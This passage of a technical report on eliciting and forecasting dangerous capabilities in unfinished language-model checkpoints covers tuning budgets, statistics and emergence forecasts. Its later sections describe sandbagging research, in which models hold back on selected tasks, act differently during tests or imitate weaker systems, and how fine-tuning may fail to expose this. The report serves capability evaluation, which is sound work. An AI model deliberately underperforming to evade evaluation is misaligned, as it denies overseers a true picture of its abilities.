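A demonstration can teach a model something new with very little information. In the noughts-and-crosses test described earlier, one demonstration could supply a complete winning strategy. The first player chooses from 9, then 7, 5 and 3 squares, so even if the model gave every open square equal probability, specifying four moves would take less than 10 bits. Judged by the bit count, the model would seem to have had the ability already, even though the demonstration supplied the strategy.

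Dangerous knowledge could have the same structure. A checkpoint might be able to give every step of a harmful procedure except one, and the missing fact might take only a few bits to state. EDL is also an average over all the test questions. Donoway and colleagues calculate that a rule that saves Δ bits on a share π of the questions improves the average by π · Δ bits. A fact that saves 10 bits on 1% of questions therefore improves the average by only 0.1 bits, even if those are the questions that matter most.

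Many skills are also combinations of simpler ones. A checkpoint may be able to read an error message and to edit a file, but never have edited a file in response to an error message. A handful of demonstrations could teach it to do so, and whether that brings out an ability or creates one is partly a matter of definition. The multiplication experiment shows how much the answer depends on what the model has already learned. A skill that takes a lot of training to teach an early checkpoint may take almost none for one saved a few weeks later.

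For some safety decisions, it matters less whether tuning surfaced an ability or taught it. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* lists fine-tuning on the particular dangerous task as one of two common elicitation methods, and the tuning it describes can change any part of the model. Under this approach, an ability that the tuning added also counts if an attacker could obtain similar data. The distinction matters more when a developer wants to know what the model learned in the main training run, or how much effort an attacker would need.

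### What a tester can compute from training logs

A developer that already tunes its checkpoints has most of what EDL requires, because training programs normally record the loss on each batch before updating the weights. The tester adds up these losses over the answer tokens for the first epoch only, then subtracts n times the final loss on held-out examples. Logged losses are usually per-token averages in natural-log units, so the tester multiplies by the number of answer tokens and divides by 0.693 to convert to bits. In the 1,000-example case above, with one answer token each, the log would show an average first-epoch loss of about 0.69 and a final test loss of about 0.28.

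Batch size can badly distort the result. If the first checkpoint in that contrast were trained on all five examples in one batch, training on one example would not lower the recorded loss on any other. If each loss were 2.0 bits, the EDL would be 10 − 2 = 8 bits instead of 2.1. A learning rate that starts very low has a similar effect, because the early losses stay high for longer. EDL depends on the training procedure, so comparisons between checkpoints need the same batch size, learning rates and examples.

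One run gives only one value, so to see whether the bits per example rise or fall, the tester has to repeat the tuning with, say, 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 examples and measure the held-out loss each time. The order of the examples also affects the result, especially in small sets, so each size needs several runs with different orders. A run with shuffled answers should give a value near zero. If it does not, something is wrong with the measurement.

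All of this applies only to supervised tuning. Donoway and colleagues leave the extension to RL for later work, so testers cannot yet use EDL to settle the dispute over whether RL adds ability. Those who tune with RL can instead use the pass@k comparison described earlier.

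## How to set the tuning budget

Tuning one checkpoint on six training set sizes, with several orderings of each, takes dozens of runs, and a developer may want to test ten or more checkpoints. So the developer has to decide beforehand how much to tune each one. Too little tuning leaves ability hidden, while too much can teach the checkpoint things it did not learn in the main run.

### What the budget covers

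Evaluators usually state a tuning budget as a number of examples, but the number of training steps matters too. With three epochs and batches of 32, 10 examples give 3 updates to the weights, while 10,000 give about 940. A low score after tuning on 10 examples may just mean that the model barely trained. When Greenblatt and colleagues unlocked models with a single demonstration, they trained on it hundreds of times. Evaluators should therefore allow more epochs for small sets.

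Recovery also rises with the number of parameters trained, so a score can level off below what the model could reach if the adapter is small. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained all the weights of their model partly for this reason.

Compute rarely limits supervised tuning. LIMA trained on 750,000 tokens 15 times, for a total of about 11 million, or roughly a millionth of the 11.8 trillion used to train 801-30B-A3B. A thousand such runs would use about 0.1% as many tokens as training that model did. RL takes far more compute because the model has to generate many attempts at each problem.

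The learning rate, adapter size and random seed all need trials. Testing five set sizes at three learning rates with three seeds each takes 45 runs. Every set size should get the same number of trials, because the best of many runs tends to look better than the best of a few. Suppose 20 recipes all have a true score of 41% on a 500-question test. If their errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 45% on average. (Recipes tested on the same questions make related errors, so the real inflation is smaller.)

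Expert time often runs out first. In the sandbagging contest, Taylor and colleagues gave the searching team 80 person-hours for the phase that allowed training, or 16 hours for each of the five models. The team also received up to 16 demonstrations of each test from a stronger model and could prepare its methods before the 80 hours began. Human demonstrations take more expert time. If an expert needs half an hour for each one, 100 take 50 hours and 10,000 take 5,000 hours, which is more than two years' work for one person.

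### Three rules for setting the limit

The most direct rule is to keep tuning until the score stops rising. This is meant to measure what the evaluator wants to know, but nobody can tell in advance how much tuning it will take. If the score is still rising after 100,000 examples, the evaluator is probably measuring how well the checkpoint learns the task instead of what it could already do.

A developer can instead set the budget to what a realistic misuser could spend. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, did this at OpenAI before the company released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. They imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills, good RL software, relevant data and a seven-figure dollar budget for GPU time, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They then tuned a near-final checkpoint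 of the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as that attacker might. If the developer doesn't intend to release the checkpoint, the equivalent attacker is someone who steals the weights.

This rule ties the budget to the danger, but developers can leave its terms vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy that links elicitation to the resources of likely attackers. It scores the policy 75% on this point and notes that the policy could be more detailed about those resources and about how much compute goes into fine-tuning.

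Redwood Research argues that the developer should compare its testers' labor and skills with the attackers'. A hundred full-time contractors are probably more numerous and skilled than the lone terrorists they stand in for, but not than the whole community of people who modify open models. Tuning methods also improve. A developer can repeat its tests with newer methods while the model stays on its own servers, but it can't recall stolen weights. If the budget is meant to cover theft, it should therefore allow for methods that don't exist yet, which is hard to do precisely.

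The third option is to set the tuning budget as a fixed share of training compute. This is meant to make scores from different checkpoints comparable, but within a single run it gives later checkpoints more tuning. At 0.05% of the tokens seen so far, a checkpoint at 4 trillion tokens would get 2 billion tokens of tuning and one at 12 trillion would get 6 billion, so part of any rise in the tuned score could come from the larger budget. A fixed amount of tuning avoids this, although it may suit some checkpoints better than others. Every checkpoint of 801-30B-A3B, for example, was tuned on the same set.

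A budget set as a share of training compute also has no connection with risk. If a training run costs $100 million, 0.1% of it is $100,000, at most a tenth of what Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker would spend. It seems sensible to give every checkpoint the same small budget to track the trend in scores, and to spend as much as a misuser could when a score comes near a safety threshold. The evaluator should still check whether the score has levelled off, because even a large budget can be wasted on a poor tuning recipe.

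### A sweep on 500 questions

Suppose an evaluator tunes copies of one checkpoint on increasing numbers of examples and tests each copy on the same 500 questions. These figures are invented:

| Tuning examples | Correct answers | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 12% | |
| 10 | 150 | 30% | 18 |
| 100 | 190 | 38% | 8 |
| 1,000 | 205 | 41% | 3 |
| 10,000 | 210 | 42% | 1 |

The first 10 examples bring 18 points and the last 9,000 bring one. To judge whether that last point is real, the evaluator needs the standard error, the typical amount by which a score would change with a different 500 questions of the same kind:

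standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.42 and n = 500, the standard error of a score is about 2.2 points. If each copy had answered a separate set of questions, the standard error of the difference between two scores would be about 3.1 points, and neither the last gain nor the 3-point gain before it would be distinguishable from noise.

But the copies answered the same questions, so the evaluator can compare them one question at a time. Questions that both copies get right, or both get wrong, do not affect the difference. Let b be the number that only the copy with more tuning gets right, and c the number that only the other copy gets right:

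gain = (b − c) / n

standard error of the gain = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Suppose that going from 100 to 1,000 examples corrects 30 wrong answers but makes 15 right answers wrong. The gain is 3 points with a standard error of 1.3, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 5.6 points, and the improvement is probably real. If going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples corrects 20 answers and makes 15 wrong, the gain is 1 point with a standard error of 1.2. The interval then runs from −1.3 to 3.3 points, so we can't distinguish this improvement from noise.

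McNemar's test uses the same two counts and gives the probability that a fair coin would split them at least this unevenly. Taylor and colleagues used it to confirm that their sandbagging models were underperforming. They required the password to raise a score by at least 10 points, with a result significant at the 5% level on 100 samples. On the invented test, a net gain of five questions could not reach that level in the exact version of McNemar's test, even if the copy with more tuning won five questions and lost none.

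A gain too small to detect may still be real, so a non-significant result is a poor reason to stop. A better rule is to decide beforehand on the smallest gain that would matter and stop once the top of the interval falls below it. If that gain is 5 points, the evaluator continues past 1,000 examples, because the interval still reaches 5.6, and stops at 10,000. If a gain of 1 point mattered, the evaluator would need about 5,500 questions instead of 500 for an 80% chance of detecting it, assuming the two copies still disagreed on 7% of questions.

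That calculation is an example of power analysis, which *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends for choosing the size of a test. The paper is from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies including those of the UK, the US and Japan. The intervals above account only for uncertainty from the choice of questions. A different random seed would also change the tuned copy, so the evaluator should repeat the last two rows with several seeds before relying on them.

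The final score should come from questions that were not used to choose the budget. The Network calls using the same questions for both one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 2 to 5 items for exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning decisions and 20–30% for a final test that nobody looks at until the end, though it says the absolute number of items matters more than the percentages. Holding out a quarter of a 500-question benchmark leaves 125 questions for the final test, which doubles the standard error to 4.4 points. An evaluator with a small benchmark would do better to run the sweep on similar questions from elsewhere and save the whole benchmark for the final test.

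The result can also be too close to a safety threshold to show whether the model is above or below it. METR (2024), an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, gives an example protocol for this case. If the developer needs 95% confidence that a model is below the threshold, it must either repeat the test until the whole confidence interval is below the threshold or treat the model as above it. With a threshold of 45%, the final score of 42% would not be low enough, because its interval reaches 46.3%. The protocol also requires a correction for stopping early, because a developer who checks after every repetition has many chances to get a low result by luck.

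### Why a flat curve is not a ceiling

Some tasks improve only once the tuning set is large enough, so an evaluator who stops too early would conclude that tuning doesn't help. Je and Raffel tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30 tasks, including legal and medical ones, using seven set sizes from 50 to 5,000 examples. Scores generally levelled off before 2,500 to 5,000 examples. Some tasks improved with only 50 examples, but others barely changed until the set reached a certain size and then improved sharply.

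Je and Raffel also found a way to estimate the necessary number of examples before paying for them. They label 32 examples on which the model has low confidence and calculate the gradient for each, the direction in which training on it would push the weights. If the directions agree, each example helps with the others, and the task needs few of them. The agreement gives a prediction A, between 0 and 1, of the average improvement across all set sizes, and A gives a curve:

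f(x) = x^p, where p = (1 − A) / A

Here f is the share of the attainable improvement, and x is the tuning set's position on a logarithmic scale of sizes. If the scale runs from 1 to 5,000 examples, reaching 90% of the improvement takes about 270 examples when A is 0.8 and about 2,100 when A is 0.5.

The average error in A was 8.6%. If A were about 0.71 instead of 0.8, the first estimate would rise from 270 examples to about 700, so the method gives little more than the order of magnitude. The method also relies on results from other tasks with the same model, which was already instruction-tuned. An evaluator would have to calibrate it again on an unfinished checkpoint, which must also learn the answer format.

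Even if the score stays flat up to a very large number of examples, that result applies to only one recipe. Changing the learning rate, demonstrations or training method can raise the score when adding examples would not, as Greenblatt and colleagues found with demonstrations from a weak model.

The failure of several different methods is stronger evidence of a limit. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss with RL on 264 computer security challenges, used a separate benchmark to decide when to stop, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. The score rose slightly, but within the margin of error. They then tried supervised tuning on successful solutions from a stronger model, and had the model choose the best of several next actions. Neither method raised the score by more than four points.

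They still list reasons they may have underestimated the model. Their training set was small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and their agent had only basic tools. Many of the agent's failures were also general, such as mishandling tools or guessing an answer too soon.

Some of those failures might have been easy to fix. A companion guide to elicitation from METR (2024) bases its stopping rule on the kind of failure that remains. It calls a failure spurious if a small amount of training or a bug fix would remove it on almost any task. An attentive person without special expertise can spot such a failure, and it keeps recurring in the same direction. Examples include refusals, badly formatted answers and giving up with plenty of budget left. Wrong reasoning about a difficult technical concept is a real failure, because it has no obvious fix. METR also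 recognizes that some fixes involve trade-offs. Telling an agent to check its work less often, for example, might help on one task but cause trouble on others.

Under this rule, the evaluator works on a set of development tasks until no spurious failures remain and they have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five most important types if new ones keep appearing. This suits unfinished checkpoints well. If a checkpoint responds to a chemistry question with another question, it needs more tuning, even if the curve is flat. If it answers clearly but gives the wrong answer, more practice with the format will not help. METR describes its categories as informed guesses that it has not tested.

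### When more tuning makes the estimate worse

In the hypothetical sweep, the checkpoint may have learned some chemistry from the 10,000 tuning examples. The evaluator can check for this with EDL or a control task, but a smaller budget makes it less likely. If tuning on 100 examples gives a score of 38%, the evaluator can attribute that score to the main training run more confidently than the 42% reached with 10,000.

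Overfitting is easier to detect. METR advises evaluators to be suspicious if a model scores much higher on the development tasks than on the test tasks, especially if it also fails in different ways. They should then test a version with less tuning to see whether the extra tuning lowered the test score.

Tuning on one skill can also damage others. Suppose the 10,000 chemistry examples lower the checkpoint's programming score from 25% to 15%. The chemistry score is still usable, but a test that requires the model to write a chemistry simulation would underestimate the model's ability. The evaluator can detect such damage by running a few tests of unrelated skills after every tuning run.

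For safety decisions, underestimating a model is usually more dangerous than overestimating it, and METR's protocol gives a reason to accept some false alarms. A score above the threshold will often lead the developer to pause and run better tests before paying for expensive protections. Those tests can correct an overestimate, but a score that is too low leads to no second test.

### When a tuned score can serve as an upper limit

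A score of 42% shows that the checkpoint can do at least roughly that well. A safety decision also requires assurance that the checkpoint can't do much better, which takes a further argument. Redwood Research describes what a developer would have to show to make that argument with either of two common methods, for a fixed model in a fixed setting.

One method is to prompt a helpful-only variant, a version of the model trained to comply with requests. An advantage is that the same variant can be used for many tests. The developer lists the ways the model might underperform, then argues that helpful-only training removed most of them and that the rest are unlikely. The training can remove a habit that appears on many kinds of task, such as refusing anything that sounds dangerous, because the habit comes up often during training. It may not correct a model that holds back on only a few important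 tasks.

The other method is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous ability itself, using separate tasks for training and testing. The developer must then show that a model that underperforms on the test tasks would also underperform on the training tasks, that training penalizes this underperformance, and that the penalty removes it.

Any of these steps can fail. If a developer splits ten tasks at random into two equal sets and the model holds back on only one task, that task has an even chance of landing in the test set, and the model is then never trained on it. Training on human demonstrations can also penalize a model for working in the way that suits it best. Redwood Research notes that on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as people did. Even with a good training signal, the developer may not have the budget for enough demonstrations,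 and training may not remove rare underperformance because it has so little effect on the loss.

The contest run by Taylor and colleagues supports much of this account. Consistent with Redwood Research's reasoning, demonstrations from other tasks did not restore the performance of Oak, which held back selectively. Training against refusals did not restore the sandbagging models' performance either. But Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that hold back for reasons of their own.

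The evidence on training against refusals is mixed. In a post about *The Elicitation Game*, the researchers report that it recovered hidden abilities in their circuit-broken models. They recommend fine-tuning first, then training against refusals if good demonstrations are lacking, and a combination of prompting techniques if the evaluator can't train the model at all. General training apparently removes some kinds of underperformance but not others, so a developer can't assume that it has worked.

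Redwood Research also thought that the models of its time were not capable of targeted sandbagging. It wrote that prompting a helpful-only variant would be enough if a developer could justify that claim. The claim is now harder to justify, because by December 2025 Taylor and colleagues could cite studies in which leading models behaved differently during tests and imitated less capable systems. A developer now has to fine-tune each new model unless there is evidence that the model isn't holding back.

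An unfinished checkpoint tends to continue text on nearly every task, so by Redwood Research's reasoning a general tuning set should remove that tendency. Prompting the tuned copy may then be enough for question-and-answer tests. Agent tests may need more, because a checkpoint may have had no practice with tools, and general instructions about recipes and letters won't provide it. The small gain from security training on gpt-oss is a poor guide here, because Wallace and colleagues attribute it partly to the extensive agent training the model had already received, which a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining lacks.

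### Published protocols and what they cost

The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarizes a checklist the institute uses in its own research. Researchers first set a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot study. They check for leaked test data and for differences between training and test tasks, fix glaring failures, and report both successful and failed methods so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. The institute cites research in which better elicitation improved performance by the same amount as 5 to 20 times more training compute would have.

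The techniques it lists are prompts, tools, repeated attempts and ways of organizing agents, none of which change the weights. Like the International Network, it describes elicitation as something evaluators do after a model has been trained. Neither document specifies how many tuning examples to use on an unfinished checkpoint, but their experimental rules apply equally well to one. For example, the Network asks evaluators to record every setting they tried, including those they discarded, and how each change affected the results.

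METR's older guidance, from 2024, does cover fine-tuning. It recommends that evaluators at least train the model to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal. METR aims for each evaluation to cost less than $2 million and take less than a month, so ten a year would cost up to $20 million. It thought that spending much more than this could strain the smallest leading developers. It also noted that several evaluations might overlap if a developer tests whenever its effective training compute doubles and doesn't want to interrupt the run.

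At the end of tuning, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to make such an improvement. METR considers a month of work without large gains to be moderately good evidence that others would need a major effort to do much better. But the first team may have missed an easy trick, and later progress in building agents could make the same gains possible with little effort.

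## What a tuned checkpoint predicts about the finished model

A tuned score describes only the checkpoint that the evaluators tuned, even if a month of extra work cannot improve the score. The main run then continues, and post-training follows. In the hypothetical case introduced earlier, a tuned checkpoint scored 41% and the finished model scored 53%. The measured 41% can inform decisions about the checkpoint itself, such as who may have access to its weights. To decide what protections the finished model will need, the developer has to forecast its score, and any forecast depends on assumptions about the remaining training.

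### Progress that shows only after tuning

The simplest way to forecast is to extend a trend across checkpoints, but raw scores may not show one. Sun and Dredze (*Amuro & Char*, 2024) fine-tuned checkpoints taken at even intervals from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. For tasks such as summarizing an article or recognizing a paraphrase, they tuned each checkpoint for three epochs on 6,000 examples of the task. For general benchmarks, they tuned on a broad set of instructions.

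On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible ending to a short description, raw scores rose early in pretraining and then levelled off, and tuning did not help at any checkpoint. On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, raw scores stayed flat throughout pretraining, but tuning helped every checkpoint, and later checkpoints reached higher tuned scores than earlier ones. The model had evidently been improving in some way that matters for MNLI, but the improvement showed only after tuning. The benefit of tuning stopped growing at about step 424,000.

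Later checkpoints may have encoded more knowledge of the task, or they may have learned faster from the same 6,000 examples. Either would count as progress in a forecast. The early checkpoints did well only when the test prompt had the same format as the tuning examples, while later ones could follow a written instruction instead. An evaluator who changes the format between tuning and testing would therefore exaggerate the progress.

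Sun and Dredze studied the checkpoints of only one small model and did not measure how much results vary between tuning runs. They also point out that a fixed number of epochs may suit some checkpoints better than others. But in the much larger 801-30B-A3B, tuned scores also rose while raw scores stayed flat.

A single tuned score per checkpoint still doesn't show how much the checkpoint would gain from further tuning. The team behind *No Second Run* measured this by tuning models on increasing amounts of data. For most models, the score rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the amount:

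s(D) = s(D₀) + k · log₁₀(D / D₀)

Here D₀ is the smallest amount of tuning data, and the slope k, which the team calls the model's learning aptitude, is the gain from each tenfold increase. Suppose checkpoint A scores 50% after 1,000 examples with a slope of 4 points, and checkpoint B scores 46% with a slope of 7. B overtakes A at about 21,500 examples, and at 100,000 it leads by 60% to 58%. A light tuning test would rank A first, but full post-training uses far more data and could reverse the order. The team found models that started lower and finished higher.

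### Forecasting when an ability will appear

Some abilities, often called emergent, stay at chance level for much of training and then improve quickly. They are hard to forecast because a flat score gives no trend to extend. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found a way to get a trend from models that still score at chance.

They used checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open model family, with 3, 7 and 13 billion weights. They compared checkpoints by pretraining loss, because different-sized models with the same loss had similar abilities, even after tuning. They described each benchmark with a line that is flat at first and then rises:

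score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the checkpoint's pretraining loss, which falls as training continues. B is the score from guessing, A is how steeply the score rises, and E is the loss at which it begins to rise. Tuning a checkpoint on the task moved E to a higher loss, so the ability appeared in weaker models, and more tuning data moved it further. The researchers fitted this curve to the shift:

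E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

D is the number of tuning examples, and the fit determines k, α and C. (This k is unrelated to the learning aptitude above.) Setting D to the number of solved examples in an ordinary few-shot prompt gives a forecast of when the ability will appear without tuning.

In an invented example using natural logarithms, k = 0.05, α = 1 and C = 1.8. The score then starts to rise at a loss of 2.15 after tuning on 1,000 examples, and at 2.03 after tuning on 100. A checkpoint with a loss of 2.10 would therefore show the ability after 1,000 examples but not after 100. For an untuned model given a prompt with five examples, the formula gives 1.88, so the developer would expect the model to start succeeding once its loss falls to that level.

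To test the method, Snell and colleagues tuned the 3-billion-weight checkpoints on random subsets of each benchmark's training data. The smallest useful subsets often had a few hundred examples, and these counted most in the fit. The forecasts for MMLU, GSM8K and two language benchmarks, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, all came within 0.1 nats (natural-log units of loss) of the point where the larger models began to improve. The researchers also left out the most advanced checkpoints to measure how early a forecast could succeed. On MMLU, the model that first showed the ability had used 4.3 times as much compute as the most advanced checkpoint in the forecast. The ratio was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA.

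For a model of fixed size, compute grows in proportion to the number of training tokens, so a range of 4 would allow a forecast for the end of pretraining from a quarter of the way through, and a range of 1.9 from just over halfway. Forecasts that early would be useful, but these figures are probably optimistic. They are based on the earliest successful forecast, even though a slightly later one on GSM8K missed the 0.1-nat limit. The researchers also compared possible formulas on the same four benchmarks they used to judge the method.

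An error of 0.1 nats can also be large in practice. Snell and colleagues applied their method to LLaMA 2 on APPS, a difficult programming benchmark that even the 70-billion-weight version almost completely failed. They forecast that the ability would appear about 0.15 nats below that model's loss. They estimated that reaching this loss would take a model with about 325 billion weights (range 250 to 500 billion), more than four times as many. They had no larger LLaMA 2 model to test the forecast on.

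The method forecasts when a base model with a few-shot prompt will perform better than chance, but safety decisions concern the finished model with good tools and prompts. The UK AI Security Institute cites gains from better elicitation that, measured in training compute, are larger than the whole range of these forecasts. The ability could therefore appear in practice well before the forecast date.

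Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested another forecasting method on 30 small models with identical settings. He recorded when each model formed an internal component that attends to the previous token, which models need before they can continue a pattern from earlier in the text. The order in which the models formed this component almost perfectly predicted the order in which they acquired the ability (a rank correlation of 0.977). The component typically formed before the ability appeared, by about 15% of the training run. But this method works only for small models and for abilities with a known internal precursor, and nobody has identified one for a complex skill such as finding flaws in software.

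Another method, PassUntil, samples many attempts at each problem to detect very low success rates. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), this makes the chance of solving a problem predictable from small models. Like pass@k, it needs no tuning, but it requires a reliable grader and at least an occasional success.

### Why equal tuning has unequal effects

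Developers want to tune all checkpoints in the same way so that they can compare them, but the same tuning can help one checkpoint and damage another. This is partly because the learning rate in the main run changes over time, and a rate that is still high lowers a checkpoint's raw score.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes two ways to correct for this. For the 7-billion-weight model, the team could copy checkpoints at regular intervals and train each copy while lowering the learning rate to zero. That took too much compute for the 32-billion-weight model, so they averaged the weights of four checkpoints saved 1,000 steps apart, which smooths out much of the movement that a high learning rate causes.

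Tuning can reverse the disadvantage of a high learning rate. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion weights under several schedules, one of which never lowered the rate. They then tuned every model, searching for the best tuning rate each time. This table gives the lead, in points, of the model with the constant rate over the best model with a falling one:

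| Model and training | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights, pretraining only | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion weights, pretraining only | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion weights, with mid-training | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8 billion weights, with mid-training | −2.1 | +1.1 |

Yano and colleagues suggest that lowering the learning rate makes a model more easily harmed by small changes to its weights. The differences are small, and some of the reversal may come from using different benchmarks before and after tuning, but all four comparisons show the same pattern. If the result also holds for checkpoints, some of the jump in raw scores when the learning rate falls will not appear in tuned scores, and a forecast should not count it as new ability. *EvoLM* found that mid-run checkpoints lag behind complete runs, which is a reason to check this for each model.

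Long pretraining may also make a model harder to tune. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B on a set of conversations. The untuned model kept improving throughout pretraining. But after tuning, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the one from 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on the ARC science questions.

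These public checkpoints came from one run with a falling learning rate, so the drop could reflect the learning rate as well as the extra tokens. To separate the two, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 to 90 million weights for different lengths of time, with the rate falling to zero in every run. When they tuned these models at a fixed rate, the ones with more pretraining lost more of their general language ability. Adding random noise to the weights had the same effect. Even with the best tuning rate for each model, longer pretraining eventually reduced general language ability for four of the six tuning tasks and performance on the tuned task itself for two.

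It is unclear how much this matters for large models. OLMo-1B had seen more than 2,000 tokens per parameter when the drop appeared. The team saw no drop in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model after 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. The tuned scores of 801-30B-A3B were also still rising late in its training run.

The safest approach is to give each checkpoint the same examples and the same number of trials, but to choose the learning rate separately for each. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* chose from 26 rates using only the checkpoint before mid-training, which takes less compute but may not give the best rate for the model after it. In that study, the best rate for school mathematics was more than 11 times higher for the smallest model than for the largest. If a tuned score falls late in the run, the evaluator should try a lower rate and a few-shot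 prompt before concluding that the model has lost an ability.

But a later checkpoint may really be worse in some respects. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) used a suite of toy tests to choose a checkpoint that generalized well, taken after 4.5 trillion tokens of training. After post-training on mathematics, this checkpoint did better on other kinds of reasoning than the final checkpoints from pretraining and mid-training, although further training had improved performance on mathematics itself. After general post-training, it was also more resistant to attacks that supply the start of the model's answer. A developer therefore can't assume that the finished model will exceed every earlier checkpoint on every test.

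### What mid-training adds

A forecast made before mid-training also has to allow for skills that the model has not started to learn. *Olmo 3* used 100 billion tokens for this stage, compared with the 6 trillion planned for pretraining. Two experiments of this length differed only in their data mixture. A mixture rich in general questions and answers led to scores of 27.5 in mathematics and 11.9 in programming, while one rich in mathematics, code and worked reasoning led to 60.8 and 35.6. Testing a checkpoint from before mid-training could not predict which of these results would follow without information about the data.

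This is a problem for the method of Snell and colleagues, which treats the pretraining loss as a summary of the model's abilities. They compared two OpenLLaMA series trained on different data, measuring the loss of both on the same web text. The second series began to improve on MMLU at a higher loss than the first. Their method correctly forecast which series would improve first, but it needed checkpoints from both. A forecast fitted before a change in training data may therefore be wrong after the change.

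To choose a mixture, the *Olmo 3* team ran candidate versions of the whole stage, tested the resulting models, then quickly tuned them on instructions and tested them again. Their report gives results for three of the five rounds:

| Candidate mixture | Average before tuning | Mathematics before tuning | Average after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 49.7 | 47.4 | 35.2 |
| Round 3 | 50.7 | 48.7 | 35.3 |
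| Round 5 | 53.1 | 57.1 | 37.3 |

The averages before and after tuning come from different benchmarks, so only the trends are comparable. Between rounds 1 and 3, the base models improved by a full point but the tuned models barely improved, so the gain may not have meant much for a finished assistant. Both averages rose in round 5, even though the team had removed leaked test questions from the data by then. Light tuning was a good fit for this comparison because the team only needed to know which mixture was better, not how capable the finished model would be.

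Raw scores could have been badly misleading. In one trial, the instruction data included special chat markers that were absent from the model's pretraining data. The model then wrote these markers in its answers and scored 0 on GSM8K, compared with 49.43 after training on the same data without the markers. Most of the drop occurred because the grader failed to find the answers.

A developer who wants a better forecast can run a short version of mid-training on a copy of the checkpoint. *Olmo 3* reports tests of individual data sources in runs of about 10 billion tokens, half from the source and half from the web. One such run on mathematics data raised the GSM8K score by 38.2 points. An evaluator could do a similar run on the planned mid-training data, lower the learning rate to zero, and then apply light tuning. The tuned copy would have some of the skills that the finished model gains late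 in training, although a short run will probably understate what full mid-training adds.

### What reinforcement learning, tools and longer reasoning add

The largest uncertainty comes from post-training, which may erase even a real difference between two lightly tuned checkpoints. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) notes that an earlier study of instruction data in pretraining found a benefit after instruction tuning but did not test whether the benefit remained after heavy reasoning training and RL.

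The dispute over whether RL adds ability matters here because a finished model undergoes much longer RL than an evaluator's brief run provides. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, studied the question under controlled conditions. They trained models with 100 million weights from scratch on artificial word problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. They defined a problem's difficulty as the number of arithmetic operations in it.

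On problems with 2 to 10 operations, which pretraining had covered, RL raised the success rate for single attempts but not pass@128, so it only made existing solutions more frequent. The base model sometimes solved problems with 11 to 14 operations, and RL on those raised pass@128 both there and on problems with 15 to 20, which the base model had almost never solved, even in 128 attempts. The best gains in pass@128 reached 42%. RL on problems that were too easy or too hard for the model did not produce such gains.

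A checkpoint's repeated failure on a problem does not show that the finished model will fail on it. If the checkpoint can solve somewhat easier problems of the same kind, RL on those may teach it to solve the harder ones. An evaluator should test a range of difficulties and report pass@k for each, because RL gets the most training signal from problems that the model solves only occasionally.

The researchers also varied how much of the pretraining data used a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. All the problems in the new setting had only two operations. If these problems made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, later RL failed to transfer the model's skills to that setting. If they made up 1%, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. A forecast should therefore include tests of the simple parts of a dangerous task, since a checkpoint that has mastered the parts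 may need only RL to combine them.

How a developer divides the remaining compute between mid-training and RL also affects the result. With total compute fixed, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. A little RL after mid-training gave the best single-attempt scores on moderately hard problems, while the hardest ones needed more RL. These were tiny models doing artificial arithmetic, so the exact thresholds and percentages will not apply to a large model. But the general pattern fits the earlier OLMo-2 results, where RL helped late checkpoints far more than early ones.

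Predicting which problems RL will fix is harder still. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) compared several independent RL runs on each of two base models. The best signal from the base model alone had a correlation with the gains on individual problems of only 0.36 for one model and 0.17 for the other. The gains from another RL run on the same base model were a better predictor, because separate runs tended to fix the same problems. An unfinished checkpoint normally has no previous RL run to consult, so its evaluator has only the weaker signals. A brief RL run on the checkpoint might provide a better one, but the study did not test that.

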